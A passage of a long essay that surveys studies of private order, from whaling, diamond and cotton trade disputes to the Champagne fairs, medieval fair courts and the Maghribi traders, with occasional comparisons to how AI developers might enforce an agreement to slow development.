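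The political scientist John Brigham argues in *Order without Lawyers* (1993) that Ellickson looks for law in statutes, lawsuits and the knowledge of specialists, and so misses how much law there is in owning land at all. Property law determined who was an owner and who was a trespasser, and the county that decided which range to close was a legal creation. Brigham suggests that "order without lawyers" describes the place better than Ellickson's "order without law". Ellickson accepts that a close-knit group needs some basic rules, legal or otherwise, to secure its members' rights. Shasta County is therefore good evidence that people can settle most disputes without the state, but very weak evidence about how they would manage if there were no state.

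Karsten (1998), in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, used diaries, laws and court cases from British settler societies between 1630 and 1910. He finds that Ellickson's account fits mature settlements where neighbours shared a culture, works less well on frontiers, and is of little use for disputes between settlers and indigenous people. In one mature settlement, in 1830s Ontario, the farmer John Galbraith complained in his diary that neighbours had cut down a sugar tree, borrowed his horse and sleigh without asking and let their calves into his orchard. He seems to have taken none of these complaints further. In New Zealand in the 1840s, settlers' cattle damaged the unfenced crops of the Maori while settlers freely killed Maori pigs that strayed, and the colony's government changed its law to give the Maori more protection.

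### Who owned a whale

Whaling is a better test of temptation, because in the nineteenth century a single whale could be worth several times what an average American family earned in a year. Ownership was often unclear, because one crew might harpoon a whale that escaped and another crew might then kill it, far from any court.

*A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (Ellickson 1989) argues that whalers formed a close-knit group even though their ships came from several nations and hunted in every ocean. They sailed from a few small ports. Nantucket had more than half of New England's whaling ships in 1774, and New Bedford had half of all American whaling ships in 1857. By 1812, 149 men from Nantucket had commanded British whaling ships. Crews that met at sea often stopped for a "gam", a visit of several hours at which they exchanged news and letters. A captain who behaved badly could therefore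 expect people at home to hear of it.

He hypothesises that members of close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximise their total wealth (welfare, in the 1991 book), at least for "the ordinary run of problems". Such norms keep down the sum of two losses. One is the time and other resources people use to reach and enforce agreements, including time spent arguing. The other is the gain people miss when a rule discourages useful work, such as starting a dangerous chase.

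To show what this rules out, Ellickson lists some rules that whalers never adopted. If a whale belonged to whoever ended up holding the carcass, ships would wait for others to do the hard part and then pull the whale away. If it belonged to the crew that killed it, other crews would have too little reason to inflict the first wounds or to collect a dead whale that its killers had lost. Giving the whale to the first boat in the water would encourage crews to launch too early. Giving it to whoever first had a "reasonable prospect" of catching it would reward the right work but cause many arguments.

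He finds three basic rules in use. British whalers off Greenland followed the first, "fast-fish, loose-fish", before 1800. A whale belonged to a boat as long as a line or something similar attached it to that boat, and if it broke free, anyone could take it. These crews hunted right whales, which are slow and fairly docile, so the line usually held and the first harpooner usually kept the whale. Right whales often sink when they die, which forced the crew to cut the line. The carcass floated up days later, when the crew might be far away, and whoever found it could keep it.

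Sperm whales are faster and fight harder, and they could capsize a boat, snap the line or dive too deep for the crew to hold on. Ellickson finds that whalers who hunted them tended to use another rule, "iron holds the whale". The first crew to plant a harpoon in a whale had the right to it even if they had lost the line, as long as they were still in close pursuit. In some places they also had to claim it before another crew began to strip the blubber.

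The third rule split a whale's value between two parties. An English case of 1808 recorded this custom in the sperm whale fishery around the Galápagos Islands, where the ship that first struck a whale and the ship that killed it took half each. Judge Nelson described another version in *Ghen v. Rich*, an 1881 Massachusetts case about finback whales. Men from Provincetown shot the whales from open boats with explosive lances. The whales sank and rose again one to three days later, and some drifted ashore. Each crew marked its lances, so anyone who found a whale on the beach could send word to Provincetown, and the killer would collect it and pay a small reward. Ghen killed a whale, but the finder sold it to Rich instead. Ghen sued Rich and won, because the court thought nobody would hunt these whales if finders could keep them. Someone who just found a whale on a beach had less to fear from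 whalers' disapproval than another whaler did, which may be why it took a judge to uphold the custom.

Ellickson's account explains a lot with one idea, but he worked out the reasons for the rules after he knew what they were. The match between rule and prey is good evidence for his account only if whalers chose the rule because of the prey. The historian Robert Deal disputes that they did in *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* (2009). He argues that Americans already used iron-holds-the-whale when they hunted right whales and bowheads in the North Atlantic, and kept it when they turned to sperm whales. If so, the rule may still have worked well for sperm whales, but they were not the reason it arose. Experimenters have also tried to recreate the whalers' choice of rule in a laboratory.

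### Custom at sea and custom in court

Most evidence for these rules comes from court reports, and Deal thinks that scholars have trusted them too much. In *Swift v. Gifford* (1872), Judge Lowell had to decide who owned a whale that one ship's crew had harpooned and another's had killed after the line came loose from the first crew's boat. Under the common law, a hunter must actually possess a wild animal to own it, and wounding it is not enough. Lowell nevertheless upheld the whalers' custom of awarding the whale to the ship that harpooned it first, which he called "reasonable, though merely conventional". According to Ellickson, judges in about a dozen reported British and American cases over whale ownership always accepted a custom once somebody had proved it. He takes this as evidence that whalers' norms created law.

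Deal argues the opposite in *The Law of the Whale Hunt*. He used depositions, testimony and logbooks from 1780 to 1880, and found no single set of rules at sea. Captains knew some general maxims, including that the first harpoon gave a crew an advantage, but often understood them poorly and disagreed about how to apply them. They settled most disputes by negotiation and a shared sense of honourable behaviour. Judges wanted a neutral basis for decisions that might affect ships of rival nations, so they looked for universal customs and, in Deal's view, "largely invented what they were looking for". Whalers mostly ignored the results. Deal adds that Melville, whom many scholars quote for the fast-fish rule, also describes practices that contradict it.

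In the Swift case, both sides had agreed before the ruling that New England whalers followed the custom, so Lowell did not have to establish how many of them did. Ellickson considers such agreement some of the best evidence available, because even the losing side accepted the rule. Deal argues in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* (2011) that the court misunderstood what whalers did, and that scholars then took the ruling as proof of a single standard across the North Pacific. Yngvesson had already suggested that the legal disputes helped create the supposedly informal norms. Still, courts did not accept every custom a party put forward. In *Bartlett v. Budd*, the same Massachusetts court found no proof of an alleged rule that a finder could keep a drifting whale unless the owner reclaimed it before cutting began.

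Deal's criticism weakens Ellickson's theory of norms more than it weakens the reply to Hobbes. Ellickson had warned that whaling norms were untidy and the evidence fragmentary, and both conclude that a close-knit community settled valuable disputes without courts. Deal writes that litigation was rare and violence rarer still. If he is right, parties who want to get back to work, have some common idea of fairness and expect to meet again can sometimes show restraint without a precise rule that everyone knows. The last condition drawn from the models, agreement on what the rule is, then looks less strict than it seemed. But two captains arguing over one carcass could both see what they were dividing. Companies that had agreed only to be reasonable about the pace of AI development would find it much harder to tell whether a rival had broken the agreement.

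Neither court reports nor logbooks show how often whalers defected. A court report covers a dispute that the parties failed to settle, with money at stake on each side. A dozen such cases suggest that whalers seldom sued, but not that the right crew usually got the whale, because a captain who gave in to a bully did not go to court. Depositions preserve what individual seamen said, though sometimes years later. *Taber v. Jenny*, one of the cases that Deal studied most closely, concerned a hunt in 1852 and reached judgment in 1856. Logbooks were written closer to events, but the officer who kept one probably had little reason to record a quarrel that ended in ten minutes, and some reason to favor his own ship's side.

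The gap matters most for hard times, when one whale could decide whether a voyage made money. One historian reports that whalers in the western Arctic had agreed to defer to the first boat in the water, but tended to ignore this when whales were scarce. Ellickson notes that this claim seems to rest on an old man's memory of a voyage he made at fifteen. Ellickson has a little evidence of his own that cooperation weakened when people saw less of a future in it, since American whalers went to court more often as their industry began to decline. But a Jotwell review of Deal's book (Jotwell is a site where legal scholars discuss recent work) quotes his conclusion that the "vast majority" of bad seasons did not lead whalers to go to court. The dispute in *Taber v. Jenny* arose in what may have been the Sea of Okhotsk fishery's best season.

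### The whales themselves

The whalers' customs applied once somebody had struck or found a whale. None of the three rules that Ellickson describes limited how many whales a ship could kill, and he sets the danger of overhunting aside when he compares them. A captain who spared a whale would have left it for the next ship, so each had reason to keep hunting even if all of them would have gained from a larger stock later. Historians disagree about how far scarcity explains the decline of American whaling, but hunting could certainly drive a whale stock to extinction. *Saving the Whales* (2004) investigates whether rules designed to maximise the profits of the early Dutch industry could also have preserved the bowhead whale in the eastern Arctic, where it died out. The bowhead was one of the right whales that crews hunted off Greenland, and the fast-fish rule did nothing to protect it.

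This is a serious problem for the idea that whalers' norms maximised their wealth, even leaving aside everyone outside the trade. The rules may have saved a good deal of money on each dispute while the fleets depleted the whales they all depended on. Ellickson's hypothesis covers only ordinary problems, and limiting the total catch would have been much harder. Two crews with harpoons in the same whale could watch each other, but a catch limit would have required every fleet to know how many whales the others were killing thousands of miles away. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would be more like a catch limit than a rule about who owns a whale.

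## Diamond and cotton traders: case studies of private commercial order

Diamond dealers routinely hand each other packets of stones in exchange for a promise to pay later. The temptation to keep the stones and not pay is simpler than those that ranchers and whalers faced. New York's dealers have traded this way for decades and have kept most of their disputes out of court. American cotton merchants have also kept most of theirs out of court, under very different rules.

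### Why diamonds invite cheating

Diamonds are small, valuable and easy to sell almost anywhere. Richman (2006), in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, points out that a thief can hide the stones, leave the country and sell them on the black market, leaving a court judgment of little use. Brokers, who match buyers with sellers, often carry stones they have not paid for and may earn a commission of only 1 or 2 per cent.

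The formula for permanent retaliation shows how strong this temptation is. Suppose every packet is worth 100, a broker earns 1 per cent on each, and he could sell a stolen one for its full value. Stealing brings in 100, honest dealing brings in 1 each time, and a known thief gets nothing afterwards. Honesty is then worthwhile only if the broker's discount factor from one deal to the next is at least (100 − 1)/(100 − 0), or 0.99. A busy young broker might well meet that threshold, but one about to retire would not.

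Dealers could avoid much of this risk by insisting on cash, but few can afford to. Bernstein (1992) explains why in *Opting Out of the Legal System*. At the time, the De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's rough (uncut) diamonds and sold them in boxes at ten viewings a year. Buyers had to pay in full within seven days, but needed three or four months to cut, polish and sell the stones. Demand was also uneven, with 30 to 40 per cent of sales of polished stones made in November and December. Dealers therefore sold to one another on credit, usually for thirty or sixty days, and a seller who wasn't paid on time might be unable to pay his own debts.

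Buyers also have to trust sellers. The value of a rough stone depends on what a particular cutter can make of it, and lasers or chemicals can hide flaws in a polished stone so well that only special equipment can detect them.

### A deal and a dispute at the Diamond Dealers Club

The New York Diamond Dealers Club is the most important American bourse, or diamond trading club. When Bernstein studied the club, it had 2,000 members and, in most years, a waiting list. Applicants needed two years in the trade, and the club displayed their photographs for ten days so that members could object. Every member signed an agreement to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators rather than to court.

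Suppose a broker shows a buyer a stone and the buyer makes an offer. The stone goes into an envelope with the terms written on the outside, and the buyer signs across the seal. His offer normally stands until one o'clock the next day. The seller accepts and makes the contract binding by saying "mazel and broche", a wish for luck and blessing. A club employee then weighs the stone and issues a slip, and the parties add the price and payment terms. The seller keeps the only copy, and the buyer leaves with the stone.

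The paperwork guards against the kinds of cheating that are hardest to detect. A buyer who regrets his offer could avoid the telephone until the offer expires, and nobody could prove he did so on purpose. The seller can therefore write his acceptance on the envelope and have a member of the club's board certify the time. The written terms also stop a broker from reporting a $500-a-carat offer to the seller as $400 and keeping the difference.

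Suppose the buyer hasn't paid after sixty days. If the facts are clear, the club's Floor Committee can fine him up to $1,000 and bar him from the trading hall for up to twenty days. If they aren't, the two sides must attend conciliation, where a panel of three members tries to get them to settle. If they can't agree, the case goes to arbitration. The arbitrators, who are dealers elected by the membership, hold a hearing and decide within ten days, without explaining their decision. In difficult cases they rely on trade custom, a little common sense, some Jewish law and, last of all, the common law.

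The arbitrators can also order the loser to pay more than the winner lost. In one case, a dealer falsely accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it and apologised. The arbitrators ordered him to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

A dealer who loses an arbitration and pays promptly can expect the club to keep the matter secret. If he has not complied within ten working days, the club posts his name and photograph in the clubroom and notifies the other bourses in the World Federation of Diamond Bourses. The federation had twenty members, each of which had to enforce the others' awards as far as local law allowed. For a dealer in Antwerp, the posted photograph serves as one of the labels in Kandori's model.

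The club can also suspend or expel a defaulter. It suspends more often than it expels, because a member with no hope of returning has little to lose by fighting the club in court.

Members brought about 150 disputes a year to this system. Bernstein estimates that conciliation settled 80 to 85 per cent of them, which would leave 22 to 30, but she also writes that 30 to 40 went to judgment. Either number is small for a club of 2,000. Dealers settled partly out of goodwill and partly because many of them found the arbitrators unpredictable and too inclined to split the difference.

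Bernstein concedes that a dealer might still gain more from a single breach than his reputation was worth. She thinks this unlikely because the trade usually sells its largest stones at public auction, partly to avoid that risk. The club's record therefore provides little evidence about the Foole's stronger case, since dealers kept many of the most tempting deals out of the system. AI developers would find it much harder to set aside the breakthrough that most tempted them to breach.

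### Families and religious communities

The club's penalties matter only to someone who wants to keep dealing in diamonds. Richman argues that neither its arbitrators nor the courts can do much about a dealer who takes the stones and disappears. He therefore asks what else such a dealer would lose, and his answer differs for two groups.

Most established dealers belong to family firms. An older relative introduces a newcomer and promises to cover any losses he causes, and the newcomer benefits from the family's good name. This largely removes the temptation to cheat on the last deal before retirement. If several children and nephews will trade on a dealer's reputation, he has more future business at stake than if he could work forever himself.

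Inheritance can't explain the honesty of the brokers and cutters. Many are ultra-Orthodox Jews with little money who often hope their sons will study religion full time and never enter the trade. Richman argues that their place in the community keeps them honest. Its leaders can withhold honours at ceremonies, roles in daily prayer or places at selective schools, and a family's standing affects whom its children can marry. Rabbinical courts can also impose sanctions, including excommunication in rare cases. This wide range of penalties lets leaders fit the punishment to the offence.

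Richman supports this with an economic model of clubs, in which a person's wellbeing depends on ordinary goods, goods that only the community can provide, and how much the other members take part. He assumes that wellbeing falls to zero if someone loses all the community goods, however rich they are. This amounts to assuming that no quantity of stolen diamonds could make up for exile. His description of these men's lives is better evidence. They usually start work after years of religious study, when they already have wives and children in the community. He acknowledges that theft and flight still occasionally happen.

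Richman also reasons that if family or community ties are necessary, other diamond centres should have them. Antwerp had about 1,600 family-based companies, and a small religious minority, the Jains of Palanpur, led the Indian trade. In India, a typical group of thirty couriers, all recruited from one community, carried $4 million in diamonds a day, although each earned less than $50 a month. Israel was a partial exception in its early years, when refugees could enter the trade without family connections. Richman suggests that the refugees were unlikely to flee and would have had trouble hiding in such a small country.

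These comparisons are suggestive, but they cover only centres that succeeded. A better test would include dealers who tried to trade on credit without such ties, to see whether they failed. The ties also may not last. Bernstein reports that the president of the world federation was already worried about trust breaking down.

### Cotton's written rules

AI companies have no shared religion, which makes cotton the closer comparison. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001) describes the private legal system that American cotton traders had used since the mid-1800s, and religion plays no part in its account. The cotton merchants' trade association and the textile mills' trade association jointly wrote the rules for most sales from merchants to mills. The Memphis Cotton Exchange, whose ninety member firms typically handled about 75 per cent of the American cotton trade,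 had its own rules for sales between merchants.

These rules leave little room for argument. A mill generally has ten business days from the last delivery to object to the quality of its cotton. Anyone who breaks a contract owes the difference between the contract price and the market price, plus half a cent a pound. If a merchant promised cotton at 70 cents a pound and failed to deliver when the market price was 80 cents, he would owe the mill 10.5 cents a pound. The mill could not claim for idle machines or lost profits.

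Such an award may not cover the mill's losses, so the trade needs the threat of a bad reputation to discourage breaches. In return, the mill can prove its claim without revealing its costs, profits or other suppliers. Bernstein argues that traders sometimes care more about keeping this information private than about full compensation. AI developers also have secrets to protect, and might accept fixed penalties more readily than an inquiry into their losses from a rival's breach.

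Disputes between merchants and mills go to the Board of Appeals, where each side's association appoints one arbitrator. The two arbitrators read documents with the parties' names removed, and the associations send the written decision to all their members. In Memphis, a panel of seven hears witnesses, and between 1978 and 1991 it took an average of 39 days to decide a case. All but a few decisions at both tribunals include reasons. The arbitrators follow the contract and the rules even when they dislike the outcome. One Memphis panel wrote that it was imposing a penalty unjustly but had committed itself to the rules.

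This strictness makes it easier for traders to be lenient with each other. If a mill unloads a late truck on a Friday evening as a favour, the merchant cannot tell the arbitrators that late deliveries have become part of the deal. In an ordinary American court, repeated favours might count against the mill. Bad weather and transport problems make it hard to tell cheating from bad luck. According to Bernstein, traders typically make several allowances before they go to arbitration, and some mills return to a merchant a year or two after a dispute. A cotton trader can wait to see whether one supplier's bad deliveries form a pattern, whereas Green and Porter's cartel had to start a price war whenever the price fell too low.

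A merchant who ignores an award can lose his membership, and the associations tell one another and their members when they expel someone. Of the thirteen mills Bernstein surveyed, twelve were willing to deal with a merchant who had never joined an association, but six would refuse to deal with one whom an association had expelled, and three more thought they probably would refuse. Banks added to the pressure, because three of them financed most of the business of all but the largest merchants and asked about a merchant's reputation before lending.

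Cotton traders had both good rules and strong social ties, so their case does not show that rules can replace ties. Until fairly recently, most members of the Memphis exchange had offices on the same street, and many firms passed from father to son. The exchange sponsored golf and domino tournaments, a debutante ball and a club for cotton merchants' wives. Frontier developers could copy the written rules fairly easily, but nobody knows how well those rules would have worked among strangers.

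The Board and the Memphis panel each decided only about two cases a year. Between 1975 and 1996, 54 per cent of the Board's cases clearly involved parties who did not intend to deal with each other again, most often because of insolvency, an office closing, a change of control or a retirement. This is what the theory of repeated play predicts.

### How far the courts stayed out

Diamond and cotton traders could use the courts, though they rarely did. Under New York law, a dealer who won an arbitration could ask a state court to confirm the award, which gave it the same force as a court judgment. Bernstein reports that this was rarely necessary but doesn't give a count. Losers had good reason to pay before then, because a court case would make the dispute public and the club's rules would add 15 per cent to what they owed to cover the winner's legal costs.

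The small number of court cases does not show that courts were unimportant, because a threat can work without being carried out. Bernstein has a better argument. Dealers told her that they offered the same terms to people outside the club, who had no automatic right to its arbitration, and lawsuits between two outsiders were infrequent too. This suggests that people kept their word mainly because of reputation, although outsiders could still sue. Richman's point about flight supports her, because fear of a court can't explain why people stayed honest when they could flee beyond its reach.

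Courts also helped the club by refusing to hear disputes that its members had agreed to arbitrate. They supervised its procedures too, and one court threw out an award because of private communication with an arbitrator.

The club became more dependent on courts after its dispute with Martin Rapaport, a dealer who published a list of diamond prices. It expelled him in the early 1980s, citing comments that cast the trade in a bad light, but Bernstein says the real reason was the price list. Rapaport had not cheated anyone, so other dealers had little reason to shun him. He sued, settled and returned, and later became one of the club's arbitrators. By the time Bernstein wrote, the club would not expel anyone until a court had affirmed the arbitrators' decision, partly because it feared another antitrust investigation. It could still post a defaulter's picture without court approval.

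De Beers was another source of outside pressure. It watched how its direct buyers behaved, gave better stones to those who followed its rules, and stopped inviting anyone who refused a box of stones it offered. It also backed the world federation's efforts to get dealers in new diamond centres to set up bourses with arbitration. Some of the trade's discipline therefore came from a dominant supplier rather than from the dealers themselves, although that supplier was not a sovereign.

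The cotton trade provides better evidence of order without courts. The winner of an arbitration can have the award entered as a court judgment, but Bernstein again found that this was rarely necessary. Before 1920, awards were not legally enforceable, so the associations could rely only on expulsion and damage to the loser's reputation. The system survived this way for decades, which is a serious point against Hobbes, although we can't tell from its survival how many losers refused to pay.

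The state still had a role in cotton. From 1972, examiners at the US Department of Agriculture decided disputes about quality for merchants and mills. Bankruptcy also led both trades to rely more on legal documents. Many cotton merchants in the South traded on a handshake until 1987, then turned to written contracts as more mills went bankrupt. Diamond dealers began to use formal documents for some stones they left with others to sell. Without those documents, courts would let a bankrupt dealer's creditors take the stones, and dealers could not use the threat of a bad reputation to influence a court.

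### What insiders may leave out

Much of the evidence about diamonds comes from people who made their living in the trade and had a commercial interest in its reputation for honesty. Bernstein notes that secrecy also helped them keep out competitors and unwanted regulation. Rapaport's expulsion showed that criticising the trade in public could be dangerous. Dealers who had lost their businesses, or had accepted a bad settlement because they could not risk offending a powerful member, might have described the system differently.

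People can also be wrong about why their own system works. Most dealers told Bernstein that it didn't matter to them whether arbitration was available, yet some who left a new Los Angeles club in the early 1980s gave its lack of arbitration as one reason.

The cotton study also relies on interviews and small surveys, but its author could compare what people told her with decades of case files. Some Memphis arbitrators, for example, said they were willing to consider trade custom, but only three of the 91 opinions the exchange issued between 1944 and 1991 mentioned it. Nobody could make the same comparison at the Diamond Dealers Club, because its arbitrators did not put their reasons in writing.

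## Medieval merchants: the law merchant, the Champagne fairs and the dispute over the archives

The diamond and cotton traders all worked inside modern states. Medieval merchants look like a purer test of informal order, because they traded across Europe when no government could pursue a debtor very far. According to a view that goes back to the seventeenth century, they managed to do so by making their own law, the law merchant or *lex mercatoria*. Sachs (2002), in *The ‘Law Merchant’ and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, quotes the nineteenth-century German lawyer Levin Goldschmidt, who wrote that the medieval merchant created this law "out of his own needs and his own views".

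The economist Bruce Benson brought the idea to scholars of private order in a 1989 article, *The Spontaneous Evolution of Commercial Law*. In his account, the law merchant governed most commercial dealings in Europe by the end of the eleventh century, and merchants enforced it by shunning anyone who ignored a judgment. He later called it "voluntarily produced, voluntarily adjudicated, and voluntarily enforced". Any of these three claims could be true without the other two.

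### A judge without force

Shunning works only if people know whom to shun, and news of a bad deal may never reach a merchant's next partner. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) showed how a judge with no power to compel anyone could solve this problem.

In their model, no two traders ever meet twice, and news of what one pair did never reaches either trader's later partners. Even the contagious punishment that Kandori studied can't work under these conditions, so everyone cheats. If two partners are both honest, each makes a profit of 1, and if both cheat, neither makes anything. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets α, which is more than 1, and the partner takes a loss. Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge, and each deal goes as follows:

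1. Each trader may query the judge, at a cost of *Q*, to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. The two then trade. If either of them skipped the query or has an unpaid judgment, both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade.
3. A trader whose partner cheated may appeal to the judge at a cost of *C*, but only if he made the query.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards him damages of *J*.
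5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs him *f*(*J*), which may be more than the victim receives, because it can be expensive to turn land or distant goods into payment.
6. The judge records any judgment that the cheat doesn't pay, and future partners who query will refuse to trade with him.

Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by breaking the rules while everyone else follows them, if three conditions hold. Cheating brings in α − 1 more than honest trade, so the judgment must cost the cheat at least that much. The damages must also cover the victim's cost of appealing, or he won't bother. Finally, the cheat must prefer paying to losing all his future trade. Each later deal is worth 1 − *Q* to him, and with a discount factor of δ, all of them together are worth (1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ). The three conditions combine into

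(1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[α − 1, *f*(*C*)].

In one of the paper's examples, cheating brings in 7, a query costs one-third, an appeal costs 3, and half the value of any payment is lost. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 gives the victim 3, which just covers the appeal. The cheat keeps 1, the same as he would have made from honest trade. At a discount factor of 0.9, his future trade is worth 6 after the cost of queries (two-thirds of 9), so he is just willing to pay. At 0.8, it would be worth only about 2.7, and he would ignore any judgment large enough to deter him.

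This arrangement also gives people a reason to do the work of punishing. Traders make the query because, if they didn't, their partners would cheat them and they could not appeal. Victims report cheats because they expect damages. Since nobody cheats in equilibrium, traders pay for the queries but never pay appeal costs or fines.

But the model assumes that the judge always finds out who cheated, and finding that out would be the hard part of policing an agreement among AI developers to slow down.

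### What keeps the judge honest

A judge with such a record could blackmail people. Suppose he threatens to report a false unpaid judgment unless an honest trader pays him a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which anyone who pays once can expect the same demand before every later deal. An honest trader therefore refuses and sits out one deal, and the judge loses his fee. He gains nothing by asking, so he doesn't ask. This works as long as

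α ≤ 1 + (1 − *Q*)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ).

The example above narrowly fails this test. With a query cost of one-third and a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is about 6.3, while cheating gains 7. A trader would do better to pay a small bribe, cheat his current partner and give up trading. The discount factor would have to be at least about 0.91 to prevent this.

Bribes from guilty traders are harder to prevent. A trader with an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to conceal it, cheat again and ignore the new judgment too. In the example, the trader would make about 6.7 after paying for the query, while the judge can earn at most about 0.7 in fees from one deal, so the trader could offer far more than the judge's ordinary income. Milgrom and colleagues think this is probably the hardest kind of dishonesty to deter, and they do not solve it. An assessor that depended on AI companies for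 its income might face a similar temptation.

### Who ran the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues based the judge in their model partly on the Champagne fairs. In the late twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from Flanders, France and Italy met at six fairs a year in four towns of Champagne, a county whose rulers were nearly independent of the French king until 1285. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011), the economic historians Edwards and Ogilvie re-examined the evidence on how merchants there enforced their contracts. They found that the fairs had many judges, none of them private.

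From the 1170s, the counts of Champagne appointed officials called fair-wardens. By the 1220s at the latest, the wardens held a court throughout each fair, where merchants could register contracts and creditors could complain about unpaid debts. By the 1260s the wardens could seize goods, impose fines and imprison people. Litigants could appeal the wardens' rulings to higher courts. Merchants could also take a case to the count's ordinary judges, who sat in a wooden lodge at the fair, or to a town or church court. The priory of St Ayoul administered justice in Provins for the first week of the autumn fair, and so many merchants used its court that it usually sat until midnight on the last day.

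The counts also protected merchants on the road. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, Count Thibault II demanded compensation from the regent of France, because such robberies threatened "nothing less than the ruin of my fairs". The fairs mattered to him because they brought him a large income.

None of this affects the mathematics. Milgrom and colleagues had written that the judge might be a local official and that a lord could appoint him. But they also wrote that merchants developed their law "without the benefit of state enforcement of contracts", and that states later took over enforcement because seizing a debtor's property was cheaper than keeping every merchant informed. No such handover took place in Champagne, where public courts were operating before the fairs became Europe's leading market in about 1180.

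The counts' power stopped at their borders. After about 1260, if a debtor had left Champagne, his creditor could ask the wardens to write to the authorities wherever the debtor had gone. After at least three letters, the wardens could threaten to ban merchants under those authorities from the fairs. In 1299–1300 they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant of Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's side and decided he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London, not those of Florence.

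The economist Avner Greif treated these bans as evidence that merchant communities policed one another through collective reprisals. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that public officials imposed the bans, and that most merchant groups at the fairs had no court of their own.

Still, no sovereign ruled both Champagne and London. The wardens could imprison a debtor at home, but abroad they could only ask for help and threaten to cut off trade. The evidence from Champagne therefore counts heavily against the idea that this trade did without states, but much less against the idea that separate powers can sometimes enforce agreements without a common superior. Such enforcement was slow and unreliable. London's authorities put the wardens off for seven years, and Florence's once replied that they were too busy.

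The bans can't explain the fairs' early success, because there is no record that anyone used them to enforce ordinary commercial contracts before 1260. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that most merchants paid their debts because a defaulter could escape the courts only by staying away for good, and so losing the best market in Europe. The cheat in the model makes much the same calculation, except that at the fairs a public court replaces the private judge and a debtor who returns may be arrested. Edwards and Ogilvie also think reputation very probably played some part.

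French rule later showed how a sovereign could ruin such a market. After France annexed Champagne in 1285, King Philip IV had Italian merchants arrested and made them pay to go on trading. In January 1297, as he went to war with Flanders, his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Tax revenue from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9, and to 1,760 by about 1310. New taxes may have inflated the 1296 figure, but the decline was still steep, since the same fairs had brought in 5,800 livres in about 1275. A sovereign with the power to restrain AI developers could pose the same danger. The merchants' main defence against the king was to trade somewhere else, which they could not have done if one ruler had governed all of Europe.

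### One law or many

Champagne's courts left little evidence of the rules they applied, but the court at the fair of St Ives in Huntingdonshire, England, left much more. Fourteen of its annual rolls survive from between 1270 and 1324, and Sachs used them to test whether merchants had a law of their own.

In 1293, William of Abingdon sued William Martin for £11 on behalf of a London cloth merchant. Two days later, Martin produced what he said was the merchant's receipt. It was almost certainly a forgery, but Martin argued that nobody could lawfully challenge another man's deed. The court agreed, let him go and fined the plaintiff. Sachs infers that the court had rules, and that people knew them well enough to exploit them.

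Merchants did not control this court, however. The abbot of Ramsey held the fair under a royal grant of 1110. He or his representatives appointed the court's officers, his treasury received the fines, and his men seized goods and took people to jail. Merchants helped decide cases, but so did unfree tenants in ordinary manor courts. People at St Ives seem to have used "law merchant" to mean a mixture of common ideas of fair dealing and local customs, which varied from town to town.

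In *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, Kadens (2012) argues that merchants didn't need a uniform law. The most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes. Custom mostly stayed local because people usually couldn't take it elsewhere without changing it. This did little harm to international trade, since merchants could rely on brokers and other intermediaries. In a later article, *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens adds that local governments also acted to protect merchants' legal rights.

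The thesis still has defenders, and Benson (2017) addresses the growing criticism of it in *Customary commercial law, credibility, contracting, and credit in the high Middle Ages*. It is easier to defend a weaker version, in which merchants in different places gradually came to share some general principles while their courts remained separate. Sachs accepts that merchants may have shared such principles, but he thinks local customs probably grew alike because merchants everywhere wanted similar things, such as quick and fair judgments, not because a single body of law spread across Europe.

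Like the whaling cases, these rolls leave out the disputes that people settled privately, and St Ives was only one English fair. Its records are enough to refute the claim that the same merchant law applied everywhere, but they can't show how often merchants managed without any court.

The history matters beyond medieval studies because people have used it to argue for corporate self-regulation. According to *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2005), the published version of Sachs's research, some modern writers treat global companies as heirs of the medieval merchants and urge them to replace conflicting national laws with rules of their own. The article denies that the Middle Ages provide a precedent for this, but takes no position on whether it would be wise. Similarly, AI companies might be able to run a registry like the one in the model even though medieval merchants did not.

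### The Maghribi traders

Private letters are a better place than court rolls to look for informal enforcement. The most famous collection comes from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom where Jews in old Cairo put papers they no longer needed. It includes letters by Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?* (Klein 2008) summarises Greif's influential reading, in which these merchants sustained trade without state enforcement through close ties, repeated dealings and careful records.

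Maghribi merchants often sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could steal some of the money or lie about the price. Greif argues that the merchants formed a coalition to prevent this. They hired agents only from within the group, paid them enough to make the work worth keeping, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated any member. Even merchants who had not been cheated had a reason to join the boycott, because a known cheat had little future work to lose and so would have needed higher pay to stay honest than an agent with a good name.

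In one of Greif's best-known examples, from about 1055, traders in old Cairo heard that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a merchant's money. Abun complained in a letter that merchants as far away as Sicily had stopped dealing with him. Greif's account predicts this response, but a merchant might also avoid a suspected thief out of caution, without any common policy of punishing him. Stronger evidence would be merchants turning down an agent whom they still expected to be honest with them.

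In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), Edwards and Ogilvie re-examine the letters and reject Greif's interpretation. They argue that the Maghribis used formal legal mechanisms and did business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) with a quantitative analysis of the available documents. He concludes that the legal system played only a marginal role in controlling agents overseas, and accuses his critics of citing legal actions that had nothing to do with trade.

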